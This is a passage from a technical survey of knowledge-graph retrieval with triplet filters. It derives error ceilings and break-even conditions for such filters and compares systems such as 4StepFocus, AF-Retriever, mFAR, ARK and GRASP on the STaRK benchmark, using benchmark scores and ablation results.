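The theorem also requires every possible set to be retrievable without error. Weller and colleagues did not derive a bound for systems that may get some sets wrong, and they cannot predict which sets a given model will miss. Real users ask for only a tiny share of the possible sets, so only experiments can show how much a filter improves on similarity search for their questions.

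### The filter's own ceiling

A filter brings its own errors. Take a strict filter and a question with one right answer. The answer survives if the language model writes every triplet correctly, the program links every constant to the right node, and the graph contains every edge that the triplets require. If any of these fails, the answer is normally lost (a wrong triplet may happen to be true of it, but the calculation here ignores such luck). Let $p_i$, $l_i$ and $e_i$ be the success rates of parsing, linking and edge coverage for triplet $i$. If failures are independent, the chance of survival with $m$ triplets is

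$$S=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i\,l_i\,e_i$$

If parsing succeeds 95% of the time, linking succeeds 90% of the time and edge coverage is 95% (rates invented for illustration), one triplet keeps the right answer with probability $0.95\times0.90\times0.95\approx0.81$. Two independent triplets keep it with probability $0.81225^2\approx0.66$, three with probability 0.54 and four with probability 0.44. Unless the system can bypass the filter, no reranker can raise Hit@1 above these values.

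The independence assumption has only a moderate effect on survival, which is 0.81 if both triplets always fail on the same questions and 0.62 if their failures overlap as little as possible.

A linking error does not remove the answer when 4StepFocus finds no node and drops the triplet. If half of the linking errors are of this kind, the answer's chance of surviving one triplet rises to $0.05+0.81=0.86$, and its chance of surviving two rises to 0.74.

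When a question has several right answers, the filter is more likely to keep at least one. A parsing or linking error affects all the answers at once, but a missing edge usually affects only one. With three right answers and independent gaps in the graph, the chance that at least one passes a two-triplet filter is about 0.73. The expected share that passes is still 0.66, so the ceiling on recall does not change.

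### The break-even point

Let $b$ be the Hit@1 of similarity ranking alone, and let $a$ be the share of questions with a surviving answer on which that answer ends up first. The filtered system has a Hit@1 of $S\times a$, so it wins when

$$a>\frac{b}{S}$$

With $S=0.66$, the requirement rises quickly as the competing ranker improves:

| Hit@1 of similarity alone ($b$) | Success rate needed among survivors ($a$) |
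|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | Impossible |

A filter can easily beat a weak ranker. If $b$ is 0.30 and only two candidates survive, picking one at random is right half the time, which is enough to beat the ranker. If ten survive, the system still needs to rank them well. Extra triplets usually leave fewer candidates and so raise $a$, but each one lowers $S$. At these error rates and with $b=0.30$, adding a sixth triplet would make the filter less accurate than the competing ranker even if every correct answer that survived were ranked first.

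The condition can also be split into gains and losses. Let $b_s$ be the similarity ranker's Hit@1 on questions where the filter keeps the answer, and $b_r$ its Hit@1 on questions where the filter removes it. The filter wins when

$$S\,(a-b_s)>(1-S)\,b_r$$

If both systems rank by the same similarity scores, removing wrong candidates cannot push the right one down, so $a$ is at least $b_s$. All the harm therefore comes from the right side of the inequality. This harm is small if the questions the filter fails on are also hard for similarity search, for example because they use an obscure name, and greatest if similarity search would have answered them easily.

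### How unfiltered candidates soften the ceiling

In 4StepFocus, Boer and colleagues also add unfiltered candidates, ranked below every candidate that passed the filter. These additions can raise Recall@20, but Hit@1 still cannot exceed $S$ except where no candidate passed.

In AF-Retriever, the reranker can put them first. If $r$ is the chance that a removed answer gets one of the places kept for unfiltered candidates, the ceiling rises to

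$$S+(1-S)\,r$$

This assumes that every right answer that survives the filter reaches the reranker, but the limit of 13 filtered candidates could exclude some. With $S=0.66$ and an invented $r$ of 0.4, the ceiling is 0.80.

The extra candidates may also make the reranker less accurate. Suppose it ranks a surviving right answer first 70% of the time and a rescued one first 50% of the time. The rescued answers add $0.34\times0.4\times0.5\approx0.07$ to Hit@1. The success rate among survivors would have to fall from 0.70 to about 0.60 to cancel this gain. Reserving places is therefore likely to help when the filter often fails, but unlikely to help when $S$ is close to 1 and there is little to rescue.

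### Trees, loops and false candidates

The calculation so far covers only right answers that the filter removes. Repeated set intersection can also keep wrong answers, even with perfect triplets and a complete graph, as it did for papers that cite another paper by the same author. Whether this can happen depends on the shape of the question, which can be drawn with a point for each variable and a line for each triplet between two variables. If the drawing has no loops, it is a tree, and the procedure is exact.

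The procedure never removes a correct candidate, whatever the shape. Each node in a complete match has the edges it needs to the match's other nodes, so none of them can be the first removed. In a tree, every surviving candidate for the target variable is also correct. The procedure stops only when nothing changes, so each survivor has the required edge to at least one surviving node for every neighboring variable. Choosing one such node for each neighbor and continuing outward in the same way produces a complete match, because a tree has only one path to each variable and no later choice can conflict with an earlier one.

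In a loop, the last choice has to fit two earlier ones. Consider the question of which drugs target a gene associated with a disease that the same drug treats:

- (*x*, targets, *g*)
- (*g*, associated with, *d*)
- (*x*, treats, *d*)

In an invented graph, drug A targets gene G1 and treats disease D2, while drug B targets gene G2 and treats disease D1. G1 has an edge to D1, and G2 has an edge to D2. Neither drug is a right answer, because neither treats the disease its target gene is linked to. Both still pass the filter, because every node has the edges that each individual triplet requires.

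A program could catch this by testing each remaining candidate separately. If it starts again with A as the only drug, the first triplet leaves G1 and the third leaves D2. No edge between G1 and D2 matches the second triplet, so the program removes A. Fixing the drug breaks the loop and leaves a tree, so this check is exact whenever every loop runs through the target variable. For other loops, the program would have to test all the conditions together, as a graph database does.

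A constant can cause this problem only when it matches more than one node, which AF-Retriever allows. Suppose a user asks for papers from "Miami uni" that cite another paper from the same university. If the program accepts both the University of Miami and Miami University, it will accept a paper from one that cites a paper from the other, although that result fits neither reading of the name.

False candidates of this kind lower $a$ but do not change $S$, so a reranker can still correct them if it has the relevant edges. To reject drug A, it needs the diseases linked to G1, which are two edges away from the drug. AF-Retriever supplies information at that distance only where the first edge leads to a single node, so it would omit these diseases for a drug with several target genes.

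### When the same entity has several nodes

The edge-coverage rate $e_i$ also depends on how the graph was built. Many systems use a language model to extract triplets from documents, and the model may record one entity under several names, such as "LLMs" and "Large Language Models". Merging these duplicates is called entity resolution. It differs from entity linking, which matches a name in the question to a node.

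*Less is More* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2025) proposes that without entity resolution, graph-based RAG reduces to ordinary RAG. Each triplet comes from one passage, so unless the program merges entities from different passages, the graph is a set of small, unconnected pieces, one per passage. A search can then only select pieces by relevance, as ordinary retrieval does with passages.

Zheng and colleagues call this an intuitive argument, not a formal proof. They assume that both systems prepare the language model's input and generate the answer in the same way. They also assume that ordinary RAG selects passages by a relevance score, while graph-based RAG selects triplets or parts of the graph by matching them to the question. The argument also requires the program to keep even identical names in different passages separate. Existing systems usually merge exact matches, so this extreme case is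 rare in practice.

The conclusion is too strong for a triplet filter. If one passage links a disease to both PNPLA8 and hypotonia, a filter can check the two conditions separately, even in a graph made of disconnected pieces, while a similarity score for the passage combines them. Extracted triplets also leave out part of the passage, so the two systems would give the language model different evidence.

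The argument holds much better for questions that need several passages. Suppose one passage reports that a drug targets a gene, and another links that gene to a disease but uses a different name for it. Unless the graph merges the gene's two names, the path from drug to disease breaks at the gene, and a strict filter removes the drug. AF-Retriever's wider name matching would not fix this, because the user never named the gene.

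Merging too much has the opposite effect. In one graph that Zheng and colleagues cleaned, their method merged three different machine-learning methods by folding "Naive Bayes Model" and "Support Vector Machine Model" into "Decision Tree". The merged node has the edges of all three, so a filter would accept candidates that match the combined edges but not those of any single method.

Their experiments test a weaker claim than the proposition. They compared graphs from four existing systems with cleaned versions of the same graphs. The cleaned versions had 40% fewer entities, and a language model had also removed doubtful triplets. Another language model preferred the answers from the cleaned graphs in 50% to 58% of overall comparisons. It judged how comprehensive, varied and helpful the answers were but did not check them against known facts, so the results support cleaning a graph but are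 weak evidence about accuracy.

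## Benchmark comparisons: filtered and pure embedding retrieval on STaRK

The break-even calculation used invented error rates. Measured scores come mainly from STaRK, the benchmark that contains the PNPLA8 question. STaRK offers the most direct comparison between filtered retrieval and pure embedding retrieval because reported results are available for 4StepFocus, AF-Retriever and most competing systems.

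### Three knowledge bases

Wu and colleagues built three knowledge bases, each with its own questions. Amazon covers product search and connects products to brands, colors and categories, and to other products that customers bought or viewed. MAG, named after the Microsoft Academic Graph, connects papers, authors, institutions and fields of study. Prime is the medical graph from the earlier examples.

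| | Amazon | MAG | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 1,035,542 | 1,872,968 | 129,375 |
| Relations | 9.4 million | 39.8 million | 8.1 million |
| Average edges per entity | 18.2 | 43.5 | 125.2 |
| Entity types / relation types | 4 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 10 / 18 |
| Text, in tokens (words or word fragments) | 592 million | 213 million | 32 million |
| Synthetic test questions | 1,642 | 2,665 | 2,801 |
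| Average right answers per synthetic question | 18.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The three STaRK datasets differ greatly in how much text they have for each relation in the graph. Amazon, which includes product descriptions, reviews and answers to customers' questions, has about 63 tokens per relation, while MAG has about five and Prime about four. Text can therefore answer much of an Amazon question, while many Prime questions depend on relations. Amazon questions also tend to have many right answers, which makes it easier to rank one of them first.

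### From graph edges to questions

Wu and colleagues generated the synthetic questions in four steps. A program first picks a relation template and fills it with an entity, for example products by the brand Radio Flyer. Every product with that edge becomes a candidate. The program picks one candidate at random as the "gold answer", and a language model extracts properties from its text that a customer might care about. Two language models then combine the relation and the properties into a natural question, such as a request for a push-along tricycle from Radio Flyer that is fun and safe for a child. Finally, several language models check whether the other candidates have the same properties, and a candidate counts as a right answer only if every model finds that it has them.

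Each Amazon template uses a single relation. MAG has three templates with one edge and four with several. For example, a request for papers from King's College London needs two edges. Prime has 28 templates with several edges, and for some entities with little text, such as symptoms, its questions are purely relational.

To test the last step, Wu and colleagues measured how often the checkers accepted the gold answers, which they should always accept. The rates were 86.6% for Amazon, 98.9% for MAG and 92.3% for Prime. If the checkers accept other right answers at the same rate, the Amazon lists omit about one in seven of them, and a system gets no credit for ranking an omitted product first. The test does not measure how many wrong products the checkers accept.

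Wu and colleagues also asked 63 people to rate a sample of the questions. On average, 94.1% rated them neutral or better for naturalness and 89.4% for practicality.

A separate group of 31 people wrote their own questions, using an online tool to explore the knowledge bases, and Wu and colleagues checked the answers by hand. The wording of these questions is less predictable. For example, one person described a bone disease as "this sneaky bone-killing culprit". The sets are small, with 81 questions for Amazon, 84 for MAG and 98 for Prime.

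### How the competing systems use the graph

4StepFocus and AF-Retriever use the graph to select candidates before ranking them. Several competitors use the same graph differently, and *GRASP* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them in its related-work survey.

KAR uses a language model to expand the question with attributes of the entities named in it and of their relevant neighbors, then runs a similarity search with the longer text. For example, a question about a gene might gain the names of diseases linked to that gene.

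HybGRAG uses a language model as a router, which extracts entities and relations from the question and then chooses between a text search and a hybrid search. The hybrid search is close to triplet filtering, since it takes the neighbors linked to those entities by those relations and ranks them by textual similarity. A second language model critiques the result, and the router can then try again.

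GraphRAFT trains a language model to write Cypher queries. Its developers fill templates with the entities in each training question, run the queries and use the best-performing ones as examples. The system restricts the model's output so that every query can run on the graph. A trained reranker then orders the results. According to Boer and colleagues, its Hit@1 on Prime's validation questions drops from 44.2% to 14.7% without the training.

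mFAR never looks up an edge when a question arrives. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Field Adaptive Retrieval*, instead split each entity's entry into fields, such as a paper's abstract or its authors and their institutions. Relations become text fields too. Prime has 22 fields, Amazon eight and MAG five. The system compares the question with each field by keyword matching and by embedding, and adds up the scores:

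$$s(q,d)=\sum_{f}\sum_{m} w_{f,m}(q)\,s_{f,m}(q,d)$$

Here $f$ is a field, $m$ is one of the two matching methods, and $s_{f,m}$ is the score for that field and method. The weights $w_{f,m}(q)$ are positive and add up to 1. The system computes them from the question's embedding, so it can give more weight to the institution field when a question names a university. It learns how to set the weights from training questions with known answers.

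Scoring fields separately reduces the blending of conditions that occurs in a single embedding. But mFAR still adds the scores together, so a paper from the wrong university can rank high if its topic matches very closely, whereas a strict filter would remove it.

*Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (Polonuer, Vittor et al., 2026) presents ARK, which gives a language model two tools for exploring a knowledge graph: a keyword search over all entities and a lookup of one entity's neighbors. The model can restrict the lookup to certain entity and relation types, and repeat it to follow a chain of edges. It explores for at most 20 steps, adding promising entities to a list as it goes. Three copies of the model work in parallel, and the system ranks entities by how many copies chose them.

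The standard version of ARK uses keyword matching and no embeddings. When Polonuer and colleagues replaced the keyword matching with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Hit@1 rose from 73.4% to 75.9% on MAG but fell from 55.8% to 47.1% on Amazon and from 48.2% to 43.2% on Prime. They suggest that the model can make up for a poor keyword match by rewording its search or following edges.

*SeedER* (Shirzad, Wenkel and colleagues, 2026) starts from entities that match the question by name or embedding and expands outward along edges. At each step, it scores each neighbor by averaging the question's similarity to the starting entity, the relation and the neighbor, and keeps only the highest-scoring neighbors. This produces a graph of at most 500 entities. A small neural network trained on STaRK then chooses and ranks up to 20 answers.

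Shirzad and colleagues also prove that a fixed embedding for each entity may have to hold nearly all the information in the graph if users can ask about long enough chains of relations. The required chain length grows with the logarithm of the number of entities. Wu and colleagues' example questions need only a few edges, so the theorem does not explain why embeddings do badly on STaRK.

Finally, GRASP combines a graph ranking with mFAR's text ranking and uses a trained reranker to reorder the result.

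### Scores on the synthetic questions

The table gives Hit@1 in percent. The figures for Qwen3 embeddings, KAR, HybGRAG and GraphRAFT come from Tao and colleagues' comparison. An asterisk marks systems scored on only a tenth of the test questions.

| System | Published | Language model | Trained on STaRK | Amazon | MAG | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 embeddings | 2024 | None | No | 39.2 | 29.1 | 12.6 |
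| Qwen3 embeddings | 2026 | None | No | 44.6 | 32.6 | 12.4 |
| ada-002 + reranker* | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | No | 44.8 | 40.9 | 18.3 |
| 4StepFocus* | 2024 | GPT-4o | No | 47.6 | 53.8 | 39.3 |
| KAR | 2025 | GPT-4o | No | 54.2 | 50.5 | 30.4 |
| HybGRAG | 2025 | Claude 3 Opus | No | – | 65.4 | 28.6 |
| mFAR | 2025 | None | Yes | 53.0 | 55.9 | 40.0 |
| GraphRAFT | 2025 | Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | – | 69.6 | 63.7 |
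| ARK | January 2026 | GPT-4.1 | No | 55.8 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| AF-Retriever | May 2026 | GPT OSS 120B | No | 61.2 | 78.6 | 46.2 |
| SeedER | May 2026 | None | Yes | 46.8 | 56.3 | 46.1 |
| GRASP | May 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B and a 0.6B reranker | Yes | 75.5 | 89.1 | 77.3 |

Both systems with a triplet filter beat pure embedding retrieval on all three knowledge bases. AF-Retriever leads the ada-002 embeddings by 22 percentage points on Amazon, 50 on MAG and 34 on Prime. Newer general-purpose embeddings do not close the gap. The Qwen3 model does slightly worse than ada-002 on Prime, despite being three years newer.

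Much of AF-Retriever's lead may come from its reranker, so embeddings with a reranker are a better baseline for judging the filter. 4StepFocus beats that baseline by 21 points on Prime and 13 on MAG, but by only 3 on Amazon. The gains are largest on the datasets whose questions depend most on relations.

ARK provides separate evidence for this pattern. Its language model chooses which tools to call. Keyword searches made up 87.7% of its calls on Amazon, while neighbor lookups made up 65.3% on MAG and 52.3% on Prime. Polonuer and colleagues also tested ARK without neighbor lookup on a tenth of the test questions. Hit@1 fell from 79.2% to 30.5% on MAG and from 49.2% to 23.1% on Prime, but only from 58.5% to 54.5% on Amazon.

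On Amazon, 4StepFocus even falls behind the GPT-4 reranker on Hit@5, with 67.6% against 71.2%. Boer and colleagues tried to explain this result with the light green products. AF-Retriever, which no longer ranks every filtered product above the rest, reaches 75.2% on Hit@5.

### Sample size and the newer language model

The scores for 4StepFocus and the reranker baselines each cover only about 164 Amazon, 266 MAG and 280 Prime questions, because scoring 20 candidates per question with a commercial model is expensive. With samples this small, the 95% margin of error for a single score is about 6 to 8 points. The 3-point lead on Amazon amounts to about five questions and could easily be due to chance, as could the deficit on Hit@5. The leads on MAG and Prime are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

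4StepFocus also used a newer language model, GPT-4o, than Wu and colleagues, who used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus for their rerankers. ARK's score on Prime rose from 36.0% with GPT-4o to 48.2% with GPT-4.1 and 50.6% with GPT-5.2, while its three scores on Amazon were within a point of each other. ARK relies on its language model at every step, so it may be more sensitive to the choice of model than a reranker is, but a 12-point difference on Prime is large enough to make comparisons between systems with different models unreliable.

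Recall@20 is stronger evidence for the filter than Hit@1, because a better reranker cannot raise it. On samples of the same size, ada-002 embeddings alone had a Recall@20 of 49.3% on MAG and 37.9% on Prime. 4StepFocus, which uses the same embedding model after its filter, reached 65.8% and 55.9%. GPT-4o may still have helped by writing better triplets, but the gain must come from the choice of candidates.

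AF-Retriever's recall is harder to compare. On Amazon, its Recall@20 is 35.5%, far below the 53.3% that Wu and colleagues report for ada-002. But Boer and colleagues' own similarity search has a Recall@20 of only 35.7% despite a slightly higher Hit@1 than ada-002, so the two teams probably computed recall differently, perhaps for questions with more than 20 right answers.

Three systems in the table used GPT-4o or have a published score with it, which allows a rough comparison on one model:

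| System with GPT-4o | Amazon | MAG | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4StepFocus (a tenth of the questions) | 47.6 | 53.8 | 39.3 |
| KAR | 54.2 | 50.5 | 30.4 |
| ARK | 55.1 | 67.0 | 36.0 |

4StepFocus scores highest only on Prime, where its lead over ARK is within the margin of error. Using the graph clearly helps on relational questions, but these scores are weak evidence that filtering candidates in advance is the best way to use it.

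### The choice of baseline

Pure embedding retrieval can also score higher than it did with ada-002. Li and colleagues trained Contriever, an older open embedding model, on STaRK's training questions. They still used one embedding per entry, with no keyword search or filter. On Prime, the trained model scored 32.5%, compared with 12.6% for ada-002. Training made less difference on MAG, where the model scored 37.1%, and on Amazon it scored 38.3%, about the same as ada-002.

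A version of mFAR that uses only embeddings, one for each field, reached 37.5% on Prime, within two points of 4StepFocus. So on Prime, a developer with thousands of training questions can close much of the gap between ada-002 and the triplet filter. For a developer without them, the filter has a clear practical advantage, because 4StepFocus needs no training.

SeedER, a trained system, scored 43.3% on Amazon, 52.7% on MAG and 43.2% on Prime with ada-002 embeddings. These scores are 4, 24 and 31 points above those of the same embeddings without the graph. The gains may reflect training as well as the graph, but Shirzad and colleagues also tested the expansion step, which follows graph edges to find more candidates, on its own with Qwen embeddings. On Prime, it raised Recall@20 from 44.1% to 54.3% but left Hit@1 at 15.4%, so the system still needed a better way to rank the additional correct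 answers.

The same method can also score very differently in different papers. Wu and colleagues report a Hit@1 of 25.9% on MAG for BM25, the keyword method, while Li and colleagues report 47.1%, which is higher than the GPT-4 reranker's score. Plain Qwen embeddings score 38.2% on MAG in Shirzad and colleagues' paper and 32.6% in Tao and colleagues' paper. Differences in how each team formats the entries or runs the method may explain these gaps. A lead of a few points between systems from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

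mFAR suffered from a less favorable choice. Li and colleagues tested five versions, and the one with the best average scored 53.0%, 55.9% and 40.0% on the three knowledge bases. Boer and colleagues compared AF-Retriever with a version that scored 41.2% on Amazon, which gave AF-Retriever a lead of 20 points. Tao and colleagues trained mFAR again and got 58.7% on Amazon, which reduces the lead to 2.5 points. AF-Retriever also has a language model as a reranker, and mFAR has none. On MAG, AF-Retriever remains more than 20 points ahead of every version.

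### Questions that suit the filter

STaRK's synthetic questions favor graph filters because Wu and colleagues started each one from edges in the graph, so every right answer has the edges the question requires. In the survival formula from the theory section, this sets edge coverage $e_i$ to 1. With the other invented rates unchanged, a right answer would survive two triplets 73% of the time instead of 66%. Real graphs have gaps, so a strict filter would do worse on them than on STaRK.

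The templates also limit the synthetic questions to relations that the graph can express, and the language model's prompt lists the same relation types. Real users may ask about relations that the graph does not record.

The advantage is larger still for trained systems. mFAR, GraphRAFT, SeedER and GRASP learned from questions that Wu and colleagues had generated with the same templates as the test questions. The four systems' scores therefore show how well they perform after training on thousands of very similar questions. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested GRASP on other knowledge bases, and they expect a change of knowledge base to affect its query writing most.

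AF-Retriever involves no training, but Boer and colleagues adapted it to MAG. On synthetic validation questions, hiding the type "field of study" from the language model raised Hit@20 from 88.0% to 95.9%. Their other validation results for MAG match the version with the type hidden. This adjustment is small compared with training, but a user with a new knowledge base would have to discover it.

The descriptive half of each question comes from the gold answer's own text, which helps similarity search because the question and that text are likely to resemble each other. A user who has never read the entry may describe the same thing in different words. Wu and colleagues reduced the resemblance by having a second language model rephrase the questions, but they did not measure how much remained.

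### Human-written questions

The human-written questions are a partial check on these biases. The people who wrote them did not have to follow the templates, although they did explore the same knowledge bases. Published Hit@1 scores, in percent, are:

| System | Amazon | MAG | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 embeddings | 39.5 | 28.6 | 17.4 |
| ada-002 + GPT-4 reranker | 50.6 | 36.9 | 28.6 |
| KAR | 61.7 | 51.2 | 45.0† |
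| 4StepFocus | 60.5 | 47.6 | 50.5† |
| AF-Retriever | 58.0 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

The dagger marks scores that seem to come from an earlier set of Prime questions. Wu and colleagues mention 274 human-written questions in their introduction and 263 later. The 11-question difference would fit an earlier Prime set with 109 questions instead of 98. KAR's 45.0% is 49 out of 109 and 4StepFocus's 50.5% is 55 out of 109, while no whole number out of 98 gives either percentage. ada-002 scored 21.2% in the 4StepFocus paper and 17.4% on the current set, so the earlier questions may have been somewhat easier.

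Both filtered systems still beat embeddings with a reranker on every knowledge base, so the advantage of using the graph does not depend entirely on the templates. On Prime, AF-Retriever even does better than it does on the synthetic questions.

On MAG, AF-Retriever's Hit@1 falls from 78.6% on the synthetic questions to 52.4% on the human-written ones, while the scores for ada-002 and KAR barely change. A drop of 26 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 84 human-written questions. AF-Retriever leads KAR by 28 points on the synthetic questions but by only one question on the human-written ones, with 44 right answers to 43. The synthetic scores therefore seem to overstate AF-Retriever's advantage on academic papers. A likely reason is that the templates produce questions that are easy to translate into triplets, though this can't be confirmed from the published scores.

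On Amazon, KAR found 50 right answers out of 81, 4StepFocus found 49 and AF-Retriever found 47, so their order could easily change with another set of questions.

Tao and colleagues report a comparison that looks much worse for the filter. On human-written questions, the retrained mFAR has an average Hit@1 of 69.9%, compared with 55.8% for AF-Retriever. If these figures were correct, a text retriever with no graph filter would outperform AF-Retriever by 14 points.

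However, the mFAR scores cannot come from the human-written sets. mFAR scores 75.6% on Amazon, but the human-written Amazon set has 81 questions, so 61 right answers would give 75.3% and 62 would give 76.5%. The score does match 124 right answers out of 164, which is the size of the 10% sample of synthetic Amazon questions. Likewise, mFAR's 69.9% on MAG matches 186 out of 266, but no whole number out of the 84 questions in the human-written set.

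The 69.9% score is also suspiciously high for mFAR alone. The retrained version averages 50.2% on the full synthetic test, and adding Tao and colleagues' trained reranker raises that to 71.1%. The 69.9% is therefore most likely the score of mFAR with a reranker on a sample of synthetic questions. AF-Retriever's 55.8% comes from the human-written questions, so the two scores are not comparable. GRASP's reported average of 81.3% on human-written questions has the same problem, since its three scores also fit the sizes of the synthetic samples and not those of the human-written sets.

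## Component-removal experiments: what the filter adds in accuracy and time

The systems compared on STaRK differ in several parts, so their scores do not show how much of a gain comes from the filter. Researchers measure the effect of each part with ablation studies, in which they remove or replace one part and leave the rest unchanged.

### AF-Retriever, stage by stage

Boer and colleagues scored AF-Retriever's list of candidates at several points on the full synthetic test sets. The figures are Hit@1 in percent:

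| Stage | Prime | MAG | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search only | 15.1 | 32.2 | 42.1 |
| Filter only, candidates unranked | 23.7 | 24.0 | 5.7 |
| Filter, then similarity ranking | 30.5 | 51.7 | 15.0 |
| Filtered and unfiltered lists merged | 33.8 | 59.5 | 35.6 |
| Merged list, reranked | 46.2 | 78.6 | 61.2 |

On Prime, the filter beats similarity search even when its candidates are in no useful order. On Amazon, filtering greatly reduces accuracy. Adding the unfiltered candidates recovers most of the loss, but the merged list is still worse than similarity search alone, and the system beats that baseline only with the reranker.

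The way the program merges the two lists explains this. It puts every candidate from the graph ahead of every unfiltered one, so merging can change the first result only on questions where the filter returned nothing. On those questions, the merged system does exactly what similarity search alone would do. The scores can therefore be split into two groups of questions:

| Contribution to Hit@1, in points | Prime | MAG | Amazon |
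|---|---|---|---|
| Filter returned nothing: similarity search | 3.3 | 7.8 | 20.6 |
| Filter returned candidates: similarity search alone | 11.8 | 24.4 | 21.5 |
| Filter returned candidates: filter, then similarity | 30.5 | 51.7 | 15.0 |

Where the filter returned something on Amazon, similarity search alone would have found more right answers. In terms of the break-even condition, the filter removed more right answers that similarity would have ranked first than it rescued. (The two searches use slightly different embeddings, because only the unfiltered one includes relations. When Boer and colleagues varied this for the filtered candidates, Hit@1 moved by less than a point.)

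The stage table has no row for similarity search with the same reranker, so it doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Hit@20 is the highest score any reranker could reach by reordering the top 20 candidates. For similarity search alone, it is 48.9% on Prime, 68.3% on MAG and 81.3% on Amazon. On MAG, even a perfect reranker would have scored about 10 points below AF-Retriever's 78.6%. On Prime, a perfect reranker would have scored slightly above AF-Retriever, though a real one would fall short of that limit.

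When the merged list contained a right answer, AF-Retriever's reranker put one first 65% of the time on Prime, 83% on MAG and 76% on Amazon. If it did equally well with the candidates from similarity search, Hit@1 without the filter would be about 32%, 57% and 62%. By this rough estimate, the filter would add about 14 points on Prime, 22 on MAG and nothing on Amazon.

### Which parts of the filter matter

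Boer and colleagues tested the filter's settings on a tenth of the validation questions, or about 220 for Prime, 270 for MAG and 150 for Amazon. In most of these tests, they measured Hit@20 before reranking.

One test varied how many graph nodes the program could consider for each name in the question. With none, which removes the graph entirely, Hit@20 was 46.4% on Prime, 72.6% on MAG and 74.7% on Amazon. With only the best match, it was 69.2%, 95.9% and 77.9%. With up to 100 matches, the default, it was 71.9%, 95.9% and 75.3%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the best match. Compared with using that match alone, AF-Retriever's stepwise widening gained about six questions on Prime and lost about four on Amazon, which could easily be chance. Widening may be more useful for informal names that people type, such as "Miami uni", than for STaRK's synthetic questions, which a program built from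 the names in the graph.

The quality of that first match matters more. When Boer and colleagues added relations to the embeddings used for matching names, Hit@1 before reranking fell from 38.4% to 29.0% on Prime but did not change on MAG.

On Prime, checking only node types gave a Hit@20 of 71.9%, compared with 70.1% for checking both node and edge types. The difference is about four questions, so the result on edge types is weaker than it first appears. The need for some check on types is clearer, because Hit@20 on MAG fell from 95.9% to 86.1% with neither check.

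The best values of α, which caps the share of the reranker's list that filtered candidates can fill, were 0.4 for Amazon, 0.7 for MAG and 0.85 for Prime on the validation questions, so filtered candidates should get more places when questions depend more on relations. But using these values instead of the default of 2/3 would have raised Hit@20 on the test sets by at most one point, and Boer and colleagues found little change between 0.4 and 0.85. The test measures only whether a right answer gets onto the list, and a poor mix of candidates might still make the reranker less accurate.

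With all eight language models tested, the filter also raised Hit@20 well above the scores without the graph on Prime and MAG, where the weakest model reached 58.0% and 85.7%. On Amazon, the models scored between 72.1% and 77.3%, some better and some worse than similarity search (74.7%).

### GRASP: a graph ranking and a text ranking

GRASP, the trained system with the highest STaRK scores, provides the comparison that AF-Retriever's table lacks. Tao and colleagues built it from two separate branches, each of which ranks up to 100 candidates. A formula merges the two rankings, and a trained reranker reorders the top 50. The text branch, mFAR, uses no graph lookups.

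The graph branch works in four steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, lists the entities that the question mentions.
2. The program looks up the three most similar graph nodes for each entity and each of its likely types.
3. A trained copy of the same model, called the planner, reads the question and these matches and writes a plan in a single call. For a fun and safe tricycle from Radio Flyer, the plan would start at the brand and follow one edge to its products. The plan also contains a "relevance text" for whatever the edges cannot express, here that the tricycle should be fun and safe.
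4. The program turns the plan into one Cypher query, runs it, and ranks the resulting nodes. A node's score depends on how well the names matched and on the similarity between its entry and the relevance text.

GRASP does triplet filtering in the strict sense. Unlike AF-Retriever, it has the database run the query, which tests all the edges together and so avoids the false matches that loops can cause. If the planner's plan has no edges, the branch becomes an ordinary similarity search.

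GRASP merges the rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. A candidate $c$ receives the score

$$\text{score}(c)=\frac{w}{k+\text{rank}_g(c)}+\frac{1-w}{k+\text{rank}_t(c)}$$

where $\text{rank}_g$ and $\text{rank}_t$ are its places in the graph and text rankings. A candidate missing from one ranking gets zero for that term. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the branches, and a small $k$ increases the advantage of the top places. Tao and colleagues chose both on each validation set from 209 combinations.

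With $w=0.5$ and $k=10$, for example, a candidate in fourth place on both lists scores $0.5/14+0.5/14\approx0.071$. A candidate that comes first in the text ranking but fails the filter scores $0.5/11\approx0.045$, so it ranks lower but is not eliminated. The filter therefore acts as a strong preference rather than a requirement.

### Rewarding the planner for what it adds

The planner first learned to imitate 500 plans written by a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Tao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the planner writes several plans for a question and training favors those with higher rewards. They wanted to reward the improvement over the text ranking, so they first defined the value of a ranked list $L$:

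$$u(L)=0.7\,\text{RR@10}(L)+0.3\,\text{nDCG@10}(L)$$

RR@10 is the reciprocal rank of the first correct answer, or zero if there is none in the top ten. nDCG@10 counts every correct answer in the top ten and weights higher-ranked ones more. The gain on a question is $u$ of the merged list minus $u$ of the text ranking alone.

Tao and colleagues measured the gains once, on the validation questions, so they did not have to compute them for every plan during training. They grouped the gains by how many candidates the graph returned and how high the first right answer ranked among them, then averaged each group. During training, a plan's reward is its group's average, scaled so that ranking a right answer first gives about 1. The reward is 0 for a plan that returns no candidates and −1 for an invalid plan.

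Because of the averaging, a plan that ranks the right answer first gets the same reward whether or not the text branch had already found that answer, provided the number of candidates is similar. The planner therefore learns what usually helps on a given dataset, but not which individual questions need help.

### Graph only, text only and both

Tao and colleagues then removed each branch in turn, with and without the reranker. Hit@1 in percent was:

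| | Amazon | MAG | Prime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reranker** | | | | |
| Text only | 58.7 | 53.0 | 39.0 | 50.2 |
| Graph only | 41.2 | 80.2 | 55.4 | 58.9 |
| Both | 60.5 | 80.7 | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| **With reranker** | | | | |
| Text only | 75.5 | 72.3 | 65.4 | 71.1 |
| Graph only | 60.9 | 88.8 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Both | 75.5 | 89.1 | 77.3 | 80.6 |

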